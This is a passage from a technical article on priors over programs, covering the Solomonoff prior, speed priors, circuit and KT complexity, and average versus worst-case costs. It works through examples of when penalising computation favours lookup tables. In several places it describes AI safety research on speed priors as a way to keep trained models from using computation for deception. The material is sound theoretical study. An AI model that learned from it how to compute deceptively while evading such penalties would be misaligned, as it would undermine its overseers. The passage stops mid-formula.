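# Priors that penalise computation, and when they favour lookup tables

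## Priors over programs, penalties on computation and lookup tables

A prior over programs assigns each computer program a weight before any data come in. The idea belongs to the theory of inductive inference, which studies how to predict new cases from old ones. Each program serves as a hypothesis, and its weight is the initial degree of belief in it. The best-known such prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, depends only on a program's length. Others also penalise the number of steps a program takes to run. Theorists first wanted such a penalty because Solomonoff's prior cannot be computed. More recently, AI safety researchers have asked whether it could keep training from producing models that use computation for deception. In both settings, a strong enough penalty has the unwanted effect of selecting a lookup table, which merely stores the right answers, when it runs faster than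 a program that works them out.

### Programs as hypotheses

A program is a hypothesis about some data if running it reproduces them, but many programs can reproduce the same data. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber asks for the fifth number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would say 10, but the formula $n^5 - 5n^4 - 15n^3 + 125n^2 - 224n + 120$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four places, and then 250. The formula equals $2n + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n+5)$, and the product is zero at each of the first four places. Replacing $(n+5)$ with a suitable constant can make the fifth number anything.

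The prior has to break the tie. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, start from Bayes's rule,

$$\Pr(H \mid D) = \frac{\Pr(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{\Pr(D)},$$

where $P(H)$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $H$ and $\Pr(H \mid D)$ is its weight after the data $D$. A program with no randomness in it either reproduces the data or fails to, so $\Pr(D \mid H)$ is 1 or 0. Programs that fail drop out. The survivors keep exactly the ratios of weight they started with, and from there on the prior does all the work.

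The probability of each possible answer in a new case is the total weight of the surviving programs that give it, divided by the total weight of all surviving programs. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) computed this for a tiny computer with five instructions: move left, move right, flip a bit, open a loop and close a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, for at most 1,024 steps each. They tested the predictor on a smaller set of tasks drawn from programs of up to six instructions, and measured error as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Its expected error was 3.99 bits with no examples and about 0.01 bits after eight. A method based on the most similar example stayed about 13 bits worse. The comparison favoured the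 predictor because the tasks came from the prior it used, but it shows how quickly a few examples can identify the right answer when the prior suits the tasks.

Combining the predictions of all the surviving hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, is different from selecting the most probable one. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3, with probability 2/3, or 2/3, with probability 1/3. Under the most probable hypothesis, the chance of heads is 1/3, whereas the weighted average over both is 4/9. Arguments about lookup tables are mostly about selection, because training a neural network produces one model rather than a weighted mixture.

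### Description length and Solomonoff's prior

The description length of a program is the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed language. A simplicity prior penalises only this length, giving a program of length $L$ a weight of $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

This does not work if every string of bits counts as a program. There are $2^L$ strings of length $L$, each with weight $2^{-L}$, so each length contributes a total of 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. The remedy is a prefix-free code, a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1. The weights in any prefix-free set sum to at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. Each weight is the chance that an endless sequence of fair coin tosses, written as bits, begins with that program. The sequence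 cannot begin with two different programs from the set, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their chances sum to at most 1.

The drawback is that each program has to encode where it ends. Vitányi and Li estimate that a program that prints $n$ zeros needs about $\log n + 2 \log\log n$ bits plus a constant, where the second term is the extra length needed to mark the end. For a million zeros, that is about 29 bits plus the constant, whereas a program that prints a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs about a million bits.

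Solomonoff's prior applies this weighting to every program that a universal Turing machine can run, that is, an idealised computer able to imitate any other. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write it as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $x$ is a string of data, $|p|$ is the length of program $p$, and the sum takes in every program whose output begins with $x$. Put another way, $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with $x$ when coin tosses supply its program. The survey *Algorithmic Information Theory* traces the recipe to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits, and to Occam's preference for simple ones, with Bayes's rule to do the updating. Short programs dominate the sum.

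It is unclear how much the appeal to simplicity explains. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Any such machine can imitate any other with a fixed piece of extra code, so the lengths agree up to a constant, but for a particular sequence that constant can be arbitrarily large. He also argues that the predictor succeeds in the long run because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very wide class, and that the preference for short programs adds little to the proof. If he is right, the choice of what a prior should penalise needs a separate justification.

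### Why charge for time

One reason is that nobody can compute $M$. The sum includes every program that ever prints $x$, and a program that hasn't printed it after a million steps may still do so at step two million. No general procedure can tell in advance whether it will. A computer can add each program to the total once it prints $x$, and the total will approach $M(x)$ from below, but there is no general way to tell how far below it still is.

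The difficulty goes beyond this one formula. Sterkenburg retells an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable method can eventually predict every computable sequence correctly. Given any computable method, one can build a sequence by running the method at each step and writing down a bit, 0 or 1, to which it gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the method is, and the method never learns it. So every computable predictor fails on some computable sequences, and penalising computation time is a way to make those the slow ones. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor using their time-penalising prior still makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the sequence's length. Their prior is also computable, but the general method they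 give takes doubly exponential time, which rules out using it directly.

The other reason is that $M$ can give large weight to programs nobody could run. A chess program that examines every possible continuation to the end of the game is short to write, but no computer would ever finish computing its first move. A simplicity prior does not penalise the program for this. In Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, a recorded lecture, Schmidhuber complains that Solomonoff's measure gives high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute, which does not fit the ordinary idea of simplicity. He argues from the files on one's own computer, most of which took microseconds to generate, while some took seconds and very few took days.

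That argument is about where data come from, and physics is a counterexample. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, notes in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that quantum mechanics is simple to state but notoriously hard to simulate, so a simplicity prior predicts it much better than a speed prior does. He allows that a speed prior may do better for things that had to use energy efficiently, such as brains.

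### Eight stored answers against one rule

A lookup table is a program that stores input-answer pairs and returns the stored answer for a given input. Suppose the data are the inputs 1 to 8, with the answers 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16. One program that fits the data doubles the input. Another is a table with eight cells, which uses the input as the address of the cell that holds the answer.

We can compare them on a simple machine that takes one step to add one to a number and one step to fetch a stored number. We ignore all other work. The machine has no instruction for doubling, so the rule doubles n by starting at n and adding one n times. That takes one step for input 1 and eight steps for input 8, while the table always takes one. Each of the table's eight answers fits in five bits, so together they fill 40. We assume that the instruction to fetch a cell adds 10 bits and that the whole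 rule takes 20. These two figures are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact size.

| | Rule: double the input | Table of eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fits all eight pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Description length | 20 bits | 50 bits |
| Mean steps per input | 4.5 | 1 |
| Steps on the slowest input | 8 | 1 |
| Answer to input 9 | 18 | None |

A simplicity prior favours the rule by a factor of $2^{30}$, or about a billion to one. A prior that penalises only running time favours the table, which ties with the rule on the first input and is faster on every other.

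On a ninth input the rule returns 18, but the table has no cell for it. If we add a ninth cell, it can hold any of 32 five-bit values, so 32 nine-cell tables agree with all the data, and they have the same length and speed. A prior that depends only on length and running time must weight them equally, so together they make all 32 answers equally likely.

The same trade-off exists for any data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, plot the length of the shortest program for a string against the running time allowed. The trivial program "return $x$" is at the fast end of the curve. It contains the whole string, so it is about as long as the data. With more time allowed, shorter programs can become available, until the curve reaches the shortest program of all. If the data have no regularity to exploit, the curve stays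 flat and no program can do better than storing the data.

Hubinger concludes that a prior biased strongly enough towards speed favours a lookup table that memorises everything. He adds that running time on a Turing machine cannot serve as a prior by itself. A program can contain any amount of code that it never executes, so infinitely many programs can share the same short running time. A prior based only on running time would give them all equal weight, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot sum to 1, so the prior must also include some penalty on length.

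### The choices that fix the prior

Whether a prior favours a lookup table depends on which machine is used to count steps, as well as on how heavily the prior penalises length relative to time. If the simple machine above had a doubling instruction, the rule would take one step on every input and the table would lose its advantage. If the machine had to move along a tape to reach a stored cell, the table would be slow too. Another option is to count the gates in a circuit instead of the steps of a machine.

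The prior must also combine the step counts for different inputs into one number. An average-case penalty uses the mean over a stated distribution of inputs, while a worst-case penalty uses the count for the slowest input. Suppose each step counts as much as five bits of length and the eight inputs are equally likely. Under the average-case penalty, the rule totals 20 + 22.5 = 42.5 and the table totals 55, so the prior favours the rule. Under the worst-case penalty, with everything else unchanged, the rule totals 60 and the table still totals 55, so the prior favours the table.

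The last factor is the rate at which time trades against length. A prior can penalise the base-2 logarithm of the running time, as the computer scientist Leonid Levin did, instead of applying a fixed penalty per step. Eight steps then add three bits, so even on its slowest input the rule totals 23 bits, compared with 50 for the table.

Once these choices are made, we can calculate which program the prior favours and work out how it will behave on new inputs from what it stores and computes. This is harder for neural networks, because the penalty has to act through training and we have to test the trained model to find out whether it holds a lookup table or an algorithm. Whether the penalty can be used against deceptive computation depends on the initial choices, on how the penalty affects training, and on what the trained model holds.

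### Two meanings of "speed prior"

In the narrow sense, "speed prior" means a specific prior that Schmidhuber set out in 2000 and presented in a 2002 conference paper, *The Speed Prior*. In AI safety, the term usually means any prior that penalises computation. Hubinger explicitly uses it for a class of priors, which could measure computation by time on a Turing machine or by circuit size and depth. The review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists a similar family and includes the conjecture that if a set of tasks does not require deception, the least-penalised program that solves them will not be deceptive.

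The two uses come apart over lookup tables. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's speed prior gives a program the weight $2^{-2|p|}/t$, where $t$ is its running time. Doubling the time halves the weight, but a single extra bit of length cuts it to a quarter. A table 30 bits longer than the rule would have to run $2^{60}$ times faster to draw level, which is about a billion billion, and the table of eight answers is at best eight times faster. (The comparison is loose, since Schmidhuber's programs print a string and take no separate inputs, so there is nothing to average over.)

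Under his prior, the fastest programs come to dominate as the data grow, but this result does not extend to lookup tables. It compares slower programs with a program of fixed length that keeps producing the data quickly, whereas a table has to grow with every new item it stores. Other members of the loose family lack this protection against tables. With a penalty of five bits for each step on the slowest input, the table of eight answers is already favoured.

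## Choosing the machine on which steps are counted

The table of eight answers was fast because we assumed a machine that fetches any stored number in one step. That assumption matters more as the table grows. Reading one entry from a table of N = 1,000,000 one-bit entries can take anywhere from one step to a million, depending on the machine.

| Machine and layout | What counts as cost | Cost for N entries | Cost for N = 1,000,000 |
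|---|---|---|---|
| One-tape Turing machine, table on the tape | Entries scanned | Up to N | Up to 1,000,000 |
| One-tape Turing machine, table in the states | Steps | log N | 20 |
| Random-access machine, numbered entries | Steps | 1 | 1 |
| Random-access machine, sorted list | Comparisons | log N | 20 |
| Circuit size | Gates | About N / log N | About 52,000 |
| Circuit depth | Layers of selectors | log N | 20 |
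| Physical machine in three dimensions | Distance | Cube root of N | 100 |

Logarithms here are to base 2. Twenty bits are enough to number a million entries, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. The circuit figures are for a table of exactly $2^{20}$ entries.

### Tapes and numbered cells

A one-tape Turing machine has a strip of cells, a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time, and a finite set of states with rules for what to do in each. The head moves one cell per step. If the table lies on the tape, the head travels up to a million cells to reach an entry, or about half a million on average when all entries are equally likely. To keep track of its position, the machine can carry a 20-bit counter along the tape and subtract one at each entry. Shifting 20 bits by one cell takes at least 20 steps, so the slowest lookup takes more than 20 million steps.

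The machine can instead hold the table in its states. It enters one of two states after the first input bit, one of four after the second, and one of about a million after the twentieth, each with its own answer. This takes 20 steps, the minimum for any machine that reads all 20 bits. But the rules take some 40 million bits to write out in full, because about a million states have two rules each, and each rule names the next state in about 20 bits.

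Hubinger's claim that a strong enough bias towards speed produces a lookup table holds for Turing machines of this second kind. It relies on counting every step equally, however many states the machine has. In hardware, a controller with a million states would need a large circuit to select the next state. The claim also depends on a prior in which each hypothesis is a separate machine with its own states. If each hypothesis is instead a program on the tape of one universal machine, the table has to be stored on that tape, and looking up an entry is slow.

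A random-access machine has numbered memory cells and can access any of them directly. *On a Model of Virtual Address Translation* (Jurkiewicz and Mehlhorn, 2012) describes two ways to count its steps. Under the unit-cost rule, every operation counts as one step, so a program that uses its input as an address reads a table entry in one step. Under the logarithmic-cost rule, an operation counts as a number of steps equal to the total length of the numbers it handles, so the 20-bit address alone adds 20.

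Often the input is not an address. If the table is a sorted list of names with an answer beside each, the program compares the input with the name in the middle of the list, discards half the list and repeats. Twenty halvings reduce a million entries to one. Under the logarithmic-cost rule, each comparison again involves an address of up to 20 bits, so the addresses alone account for up to 400 steps.

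### Circuit size and circuit depth

A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. A circuit with n input bits and one output bit computes a table of $2^n$ one-bit entries. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most such tables need very large circuits. The argument is based on counting descriptions, and Frandsen and Miltersen (2005) give a short version in *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*. They rewrite a circuit as a list of instructions in which each gate accounts for one operation and, on average, one fetch of an earlier value. For a circuit of the size we need, an operation takes 5 bits to write down and a fetch takes 17, so a gate takes 22. All but a negligible share of tables of 1,048,576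 bits have no description shorter than the table itself, so they need at least 1,048,576/22 gates, or about 47,700.

In 1958 Oleg Lupanov found a construction that nearly matches Shannon's bound. It lays the table out as a rectangle, cuts the rectangle into bands a few rows high, and builds each possible column pattern in a band only once. For n = 20, the rectangle can have 128 rows and 8,192 columns, cut into 16 bands of eight rows. Each column in a band then has eight bits and only 256 possible patterns, so most of the columns in a band are repeats.

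As *Separating Circuits* (2021) states them, the two results together imply that almost every function of n bits needs about $2^n/n$ gates and that no function needs many more. For n = 20 the formula gives about 52,000 gates, but it is exact only in the limit of large n. By Frandsen and Miltersen's count, Lupanov's construction takes 160,000 gates at n = 20, even with the best choice of rectangle and bands.

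Circuit size includes the gates for every stored entry, because all the gates are present for every input. Averaging over inputs therefore doesn't change it. A random-access machine, by contrast, can fetch one entry from a table of a million without reading the other 999,999. A patternless table of that size needs about one gate per 20 entries, and each gate takes about 20 bits to describe, so its circuit size is close to its description length in different units.

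Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, propose a prior that depends on circuit size, with weights that fall fast enough to sum to 1. One advantage is that the choice of gates matters little, whereas Solomonoff's prior depends heavily on the choice of universal machine. Another is that a circuit always finishes. They also calculate that a single exception, meaning a change to one entry of a table, adds at most 2 log N gates, or 40 in our example, because the circuit can check whether every bit of the input matches that entry's position. Such a prior can therefore favour a rule with a few stored exceptions, but it penalises each one.

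The depth of a lookup table grows much more slowly than its number of gates. A selector is a small group of gates, two or three deep, that uses one input bit to choose which of two values to pass on. In a table of a million entries, a first layer of selectors can use the last bit of the input to choose between neighbouring entries, which leaves half a million candidates. The next layer leaves a quarter of a million, and after 20 layers one entry remains. Doubling the table roughly doubles the number of gates but adds just one layer of selectors. Even a billion entries need only 30 layers, so storage adds very little to a depth penalty.

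Even so, a depth penalty does not always favour a table. A commenter on Hubinger's post gave the example of a function that returns the last bit of its input. A circuit for it is a single wire from that bit to the output, and its depth is the same however long the input is. A general lookup table has depth proportional to log N, so a depth penalty favours the wire, and a stronger penalty favours it more.

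Hubinger replied that he was assuming an intended computation deeper than log N, which he considered a very mild assumption for realistic tasks. It is less mild than it sounds, because log N is the number of input bits. Deciding whether 20 bits contain an odd number of 1s takes only five layers of gates that combine bits in pairs. Addition and multiplication also have circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of input bits. For tasks like these, the shallowest circuit is an algorithm rather than a lookup table. The claim holds for computations that need a long sequence of dependent steps, since a table avoids those steps.

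### Machines in which signals have to travel

Counting only gates ignores the space that wires take up. *The complexity of multilayer $d$-dimensional circuits* (2021) summarises work in which Kravtsov placed gates in the cells of a rectangular grid, where connections also take up room. The hardest functions then need on the order of $2^n$ cells instead of $2^n/n$, so Lupanov's saving disappears. For n = 20, that is about a million cells, up to a constant factor.

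Signals also take time to travel along wires. Vitanyi points out in *Locality, Communication and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers* that if each element has a fixed volume, N of them pack most tightly into a ball whose radius grows as the cube root of N. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay across the machine grows at least as fast. A million unit cells fill a ball with a radius of about 62 or a cube with sides of 100, but on a flat chip they fill a square with sides of 1,000.

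*Memory access is O(N^[1/3])* (2025) turns this into a rule of thumb that eight times the memory takes twice as long to read. The post applies it to cryptographic procedures that process their input one bit at a time. A program can handle eight bits at once by storing 256 precomputed values for each step, or sixteen bits by storing 65,536. If every fetch took the same time, the largest table that fits in memory would be the best. Under the cube-root rule, a table of about 1,000 entries handles 10 bits in 10 units of time, while a table of a million handles 20 bits in 100 units, so the larger table takes five times as long per bit. In the code the post describes, a table of 128 megabytes ran faster than one of 8 gigabytes because it fitted in the cache, the fast memory close to the processor.

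Measurements on graphics processors, which run most neural networks, show the same effect in jumps. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that a read takes about 32 clock cycles from the nearest cache, but 566 from main memory on one chip and 656 on another. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) finds that the delay jumps when the data outgrow a cache, first at about 128 or 256 kilobytes and again at about 30 or 60 megabytes, depending on the chip. A million one-bit entries take up 125 kilobytes and would just fit in the nearest cache, but a million four-byte numbers take up 4 megabytes and would not.

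The exact law is less certain. The post's fit to a cube root uses access times that a GPT model supplied. Jurkiewicz and Mehlhorn timed real programs on an ordinary processor. Reading n elements in random order should take time proportional to n on a random-access machine, but they measured growth closer to n log n. For n binary searches, they measured about n log² n instead of n log n. They attribute the extra factor to virtual memory. Before each access, the machine translates the program's address into a physical one by walking down a tree, which gets deeper as the program uses more memory. At the sizes they tested, lookup time grew roughly as log N. The cube-root limit set by geometry must still take over at some size, since a cube root eventually outgrows any multiple of a logarithm.

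The commenter who gave the last-bit example proposed building these limits into the prior. The first step is to choose a model of physics, which could be as simple as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The prior then gives the highest probability to the algorithm that answers in the least time within that model. In the commenter's main example, gates take up a fixed amount of space and time, wires take up both in proportion to their length, and nothing can overlap.

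A prior based on physical speed resembles a circuit-size prior, but it can rank circuits differently. If one circuit has slightly fewer gates than another but is ten times deeper, the circuit-size prior favours the first, and the speed prior typically favours the second. The commenter also expected the speed prior to favour programs that break a problem into separate parts, because the wires between parts can be short, but called this an untested intuition.

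The proposal discourages giant tables. Reading a table for n-bit inputs takes time proportional to at least $2^{n/3}$, which doubles with every three extra bits and eventually exceeds the running time of any polynomial-time algorithm. At n = 60 it is about a million. But the proposal doesn't discourage small tables. Eight answers fit in a cube with sides of two, so a signal can reach any of them sooner than a program can add one up to eight times. If heat limits the number of gates to the surface area of the machine, as the commenter also considered, lookup time grows with the square root of the number of entries instead of the cube root. For a million entries, that is 1,000 units of time instead of 100.

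### KT complexity

A lookup table has to return any one of its entries on request, and KT complexity measures the length and time needed for exactly that task. Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, define it for a string x, which here is the table's entries written in order:

$$\mathrm{KT}(x) = \min_{d}\,\{\,|d| + t\,\}.$$

Here d is a description of x, and |d| is its length in bits. For every position i, a fixed universal machine must determine the i-th bit of x within t steps, and it must also recognise the position just past the end. The machine has random access to d, so it can read any bit of d by writing down that bit's address, without scanning the rest.

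Printing all million bits takes at least a million steps, whatever the string, but a program asked for one bit at a time may need only enough steps to read that bit's position. The table for the last-bit function alternates between 0 and 1, so a short program can return any entry after reading the 20-bit position, and KT is a constant plus a small multiple of 20. For a million patternless bits, d has to contain practically the whole string. KT is then close to a million, and Allender and colleagues show that it never exceeds |x| by more than a constant multiple of log |x|. Retrieving a bit takes so few steps that almost all of a patternless table's KT comes from the table's length.

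The authors also show that KT is related to circuit size. For some constant c,

$$\mathrm{Size}(x) \le c\,\mathrm{KT}(x)^2\left(\mathrm{KT}(x)^2 + \log|x|\right),$$

$$\mathrm{KT}(x) \le c\,\mathrm{Size}(x)^2\left(\log \mathrm{Size}(x) + \log\log|x|\right).$$

The first bound holds because a circuit can simulate t steps of the machine using a number of gates polynomial in t. The second holds because the description can be a written-out circuit, which the machine evaluates gate by gate.

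The theorem holds if circuit size includes the input gates as well as the connections. In *A Comment Regarding KT and Circuit Size*, Allender and van Melkebeek respond to a reader who found an apparent counterexample. A circuit of constant size computes a table of N zeros, but the description must still encode N so that the machine can recognise the end of the table, which takes about log N bits for infinitely many N. Wyeth and Sturtivant leave out the input gates because every circuit has them, so these gates must be added to their measure before the theorem applies.

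*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates the result with the corrected count. If one measure grows faster than every polynomial in the number of input bits, so does the other. This relationship is too loose to compare two particular programs, because for a KT of 1,000 the first bound allows about $10^{12}$ gates, times a constant. Wyeth and Sturtivant suspect that the two measures do not capture the same idea.

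Both are also hard to minimise. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) explains that one can check whether a proposed circuit computes a given table by running it on every input. However, Allender and colleagues cite evidence that no polynomial-time method can find the smallest such circuit.

### No program is fastest on every machine

KT also depends on the universal machine that defines it. Under the bound Allender and colleagues give, switching machines can multiply KT by up to a constant times its logarithm, because a universal machine may need about t log t steps to imitate t steps of another. For a KT of a million, the logarithm is about 20. Complexity theorists usually ignore even larger differences, because they treat two machines as equivalent if each can imitate the other with a polynomial slowdown. That convention suits questions about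 whether a problem is feasible, but not a prior that has to select one program, since a much smaller slowdown can change which program it selects.

The 2022 review of the speed prior illustrates this with the standard problem of deciding whether a string consists of a run of 0s followed by an equally long run of 1s. Let N now be the length of the string. With two tapes, a machine can copy the 0s onto the second tape and then match each 1 against one of the copies. This takes a single pass over the string, or about N steps.

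On one tape, matching 0s with 1s one pair at a time takes about $N^2/2$ steps, because the head has to cross off a 0, walk to the first remaining 1, cross that off and walk back. A faster method first checks that no 0 follows a 1. It then repeatedly checks whether the total number of remaining symbols is even, rejects the string if it is odd, and crosses off every other 0 and every other 1. With 13 of each, the number of 0s goes 13, 6, 3, 1. The sequence odd, even, odd, odd gives the binary digits of 13 in reverse, so the method in effect compares the two counts digit by digit. Each round halves the counts, so the total is about N log N steps.

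For a string of a million symbols, matching takes about a million steps on two tapes and about 500 billion on one. The halving method takes roughly 40 million on one tape. The fastest general method therefore differs between the two machines, and no program can remove the gap. Pighizzini (2015), in *One-Tape Turing Machine Variants and Language Recognition*, recounts a proof that a one-tape machine running in linear time can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine that only reads its input and changes state. No finite automaton can compare runs of unlimited length, and any one-tape machine that does more than a finite automaton needs time that grows at least as fast as N log N.

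The theorem concerns strings of every length. If no string is longer than a million symbols, a finite automaton with about a million states can solve the problem. It records the count in its state, moving forward one state for each 0 and back one for each 1. This takes N steps on one tape, about 40 times fewer than the halving method, but the automaton runs out of states at 500,001 zeros. A strong enough penalty on steps therefore favours this lookup-table-like solution on a one-tape machine. On a two-tape machine, the general program is just as fast and far shorter, so even a small penalty on length favours it.

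## Charging for the average input or for the slowest input

A program's running time usually depends on its input, but a prior has to give each program a single weight. Let $t_p(x)$ be the number of steps that program $p$ takes on input $x$. Its worst-case cost on inputs of length $n$ is

$$T_p(n) = \max_{|x|=n} t_p(x),$$

and its average-case cost is

$$A_p(n) = \sum_{|x|=n} P(x)\,t_p(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ and the probabilities at each length sum to 1. Both definitions fix the length because most programs take longer on longer inputs, so the maximum over all lengths would be infinite. The alternative, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average-case computational complexity* explains, is to use one distribution over inputs of every length, which also settles how much each length counts.

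### An average needs a distribution

The number of steps a program takes in the worst case depends only on the program and the machine. The average number also depends on $P$, so an average-case prior depends on which inputs we expect the program to receive. In the doubling example, with a penalty of five bits per step and eight equally likely inputs, the rule totalled 42.5 bits and the table 55. If input 8 instead arrives 90% of the time and the other seven share the remaining 10% equally, the rule's mean rises from 4.5 steps to 7.6 and its total to 58 bits. The prior then favours the table, although neither program has changed.

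The average running time of Quicksort, a sorting method, can depend heavily on the distribution of its inputs. Quicksort picks an item, splits the others into smaller and larger ones, and does the same to each part. A list of 1,000 items in random order takes about 11,000 comparisons on average. If the method always picks the first item and the list is already sorted, one part is always empty and the total is about 500,000. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, point out that the lists programs have to sort in practice are often sorted or nearly so. An average over random orders is therefore too low for many real uses.

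The mean is also sensitive to the choice of machine. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, give the example of an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on every input of $n$ bits except one, on which it takes $2^n$. For $n = 30$ and equally likely inputs, the mean is 901 steps, and the slow input contributes only one of them. On a machine that needs the square of the number of steps, ordinary inputs take 810,000 steps, but the mean is more than a billion, and the slow input accounts for nearly all of it.

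Leonid Levin's remedy was to average a small power of the running time. With square roots, the mean on the second machine is 901 again. The slow input wouldn't affect the median either, but Bogdanov and Trevisan reject the median because an algorithm can have a low median and still take exponential time on 30% of inputs. If a prior penalises the plain mean, one slow input can still dominate the penalty, so changing the machine can make the prior favour storing the answer to one extremely rare input.

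### Circuits cost the same on every input

For circuits, the penalty is the same for the average input as for the slowest, whether it is on size or on depth, because every gate runs on every input. Arnon and Grossman (2021) wanted to compare algorithms one input at a time, so they decided against circuits in *Min-Entropic Optimality*. A neural network with a fixed number of layers also does the same amount of work on every input, unless it can stop early, as networks trained with a halting penalty can.

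The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* describes one exception, for gates that can give their output before all their inputs have arrived. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so a single 0 determines the output. A chain of 19 AND gates can check whether 20 bits are all 1, with each gate after the first taking in one more bit. If the last bit is 0, the final gate can output 0 after one gate delay. If the last bit is 1 and the one before it is 0, the output takes two delays, and so on.

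For random bits, the chain takes just under two gate delays on average but 19 in the worst case. A balanced tree of AND gates always takes four or five. A penalty on average delay therefore favours the chain, while a penalty on worst-case delay favours the tree. For some functions, the average delay is exponentially smaller than the worst-case delay.

### Which answers are worth storing

On machines whose running time varies, the two measures favour different lookup-table-like solutions. Suppose an algorithm takes 100 steps on every input, and ten common inputs make up 99% of requests. We store the answers to those ten and add a two-step check for whether the input is one of them. If it is, the program returns the stored answer, and otherwise it runs the algorithm. The mean falls to $0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 102 = 3$ steps, but the slowest inputs now take 102.

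A second example has 1,000 equally likely inputs. The algorithm takes 10 steps on 999 of them and 10,000 on the last. We store the answer to the last input and add a one-step check for it. The other inputs now take 11 steps each.

| | Mean before | Mean after | Slowest before | Slowest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten frequent answers stored | 100 | 3 | 100 | 102 |
| One hard answer stored | 19.99 | 10.99 | 10,000 | 11 |

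Penalising the average number of steps favours storing the answers to frequent inputs, while penalising the worst case favours storing the answers to the hardest ones. If the stored inputs have a total probability of $p$ and took $t$ steps each, adding a check of $c$ steps changes the mean by $c - pt$, so storing their answers lowers the mean only if $pt$ is greater than $c$. This holds in both examples, since $pt$ is 99 and $c$ is 2 in the first, and $pt$ is 10 and $c$ is 1 in the second. If the hard input in the second example came up only once in 20,000 requests, $pt$ would be 0.5, and storing its answer would raise the mean by half a step but still cut the worst case from 10,000 steps to 11.

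Under a worst-case penalty, storing answers doesn't help until the table covers all the slowest inputs. In the first example, every input takes 100 steps, so a partial table only adds the time of the check. In the doubling example, storing only input 8's answer behind a one-step check leaves the worst case at eight steps, because the check raises input 7 from seven steps to eight.

Each stored answer also makes the program longer, say by 50 bits. In the second example, storing the answer cuts the worst-case time by 9,989 steps, so a worst-case prior favours it at any penalty above 0.005 bits per step. It cuts the mean time by only nine steps, so an average-case prior favours it only above 5.6 bits per step, a penalty over a thousand times as high. In the first example, an average-case prior favours the ten stored answers above about 5.2 bits per step, but a worst-case prior never does, because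 they increase both the program's length and its slowest time.

A worst-case penalty also doesn't penalise extra computation on easy inputs until they take longer than the slowest input. Before we stored the hard answer in the second example, the program could have run 9,990 extra steps on each of the other 999 inputs without raising its maximum. Its mean would have risen from about 20 steps to 10,000. This is why Colognese, in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, prefers an average-case penalty for discouraging misbehaviour on easy inputs. The room for extra computation depends on the program, however. Once the hard answer is in the table, 999 of the inputs take the maximum of 11 steps, so any extra work on them would raise the maximum as well as the mean.

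### No algorithm is fastest for every distribution

No algorithm for a hard problem is fastest on every input, because answers can be stored. Arnon and Grossman explain that if an algorithm takes much longer to solve some input than to read it, a second algorithm can be faster on that input by storing it with its answer. The second algorithm compares each new input with the stored one, returns the stored answer if they match, and otherwise runs the original algorithm.

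They then ask how concentrated the inputs have to be for a table to be faster on average. Their machine reads its stored data in sequence, so searching a table of $K$ entries for an $n$-bit input takes about $Kn$ steps. If the machine could access stored data directly, it could jump to any answer in a table of the whole function, and comparing running times would be pointless. Suppose solving a problem on 100-bit inputs takes a million steps in the worst case. Searching a table of 1,000 entries takes about 100,000 steps, so the table is about ten times faster on the inputs it holds.

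Such a table helps only if there are enough slow inputs to fill it, and the difficulty of the problem guarantees that there are. If an algorithm were slow on fewer than 1,000 inputs, we could store them all and solve the problem in well under a million steps, contradicting the assumption that the problem needs a million. So every algorithm has at least 1,000 slow inputs, and a table beats it when requests concentrate on them. In general, this works when the number of inputs in use is well below the worst-case time divided by $n$.

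For some problems, a much smaller departure from uniform inputs is enough. In k-Sum, the task is to find $k$ numbers in a list that add up to zero. Arnon and Grossman show, assuming that the problem is moderately hard on uniformly random lists, that the best algorithm for those lists can lose its advantage when the inputs come from a smaller set, even one whose share of all lists shrinks only as a power of the input's length. The algorithm that an average-case prior favours can therefore change even if the distribution we assumed is nearly right.

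### When the average is as bad as the worst case

There is a distribution under which slow inputs are never rare enough to pull the average far below the worst case. The universal distribution gives each input $x$ a weight of

$$m(x) = 2^{-K(x)},$$

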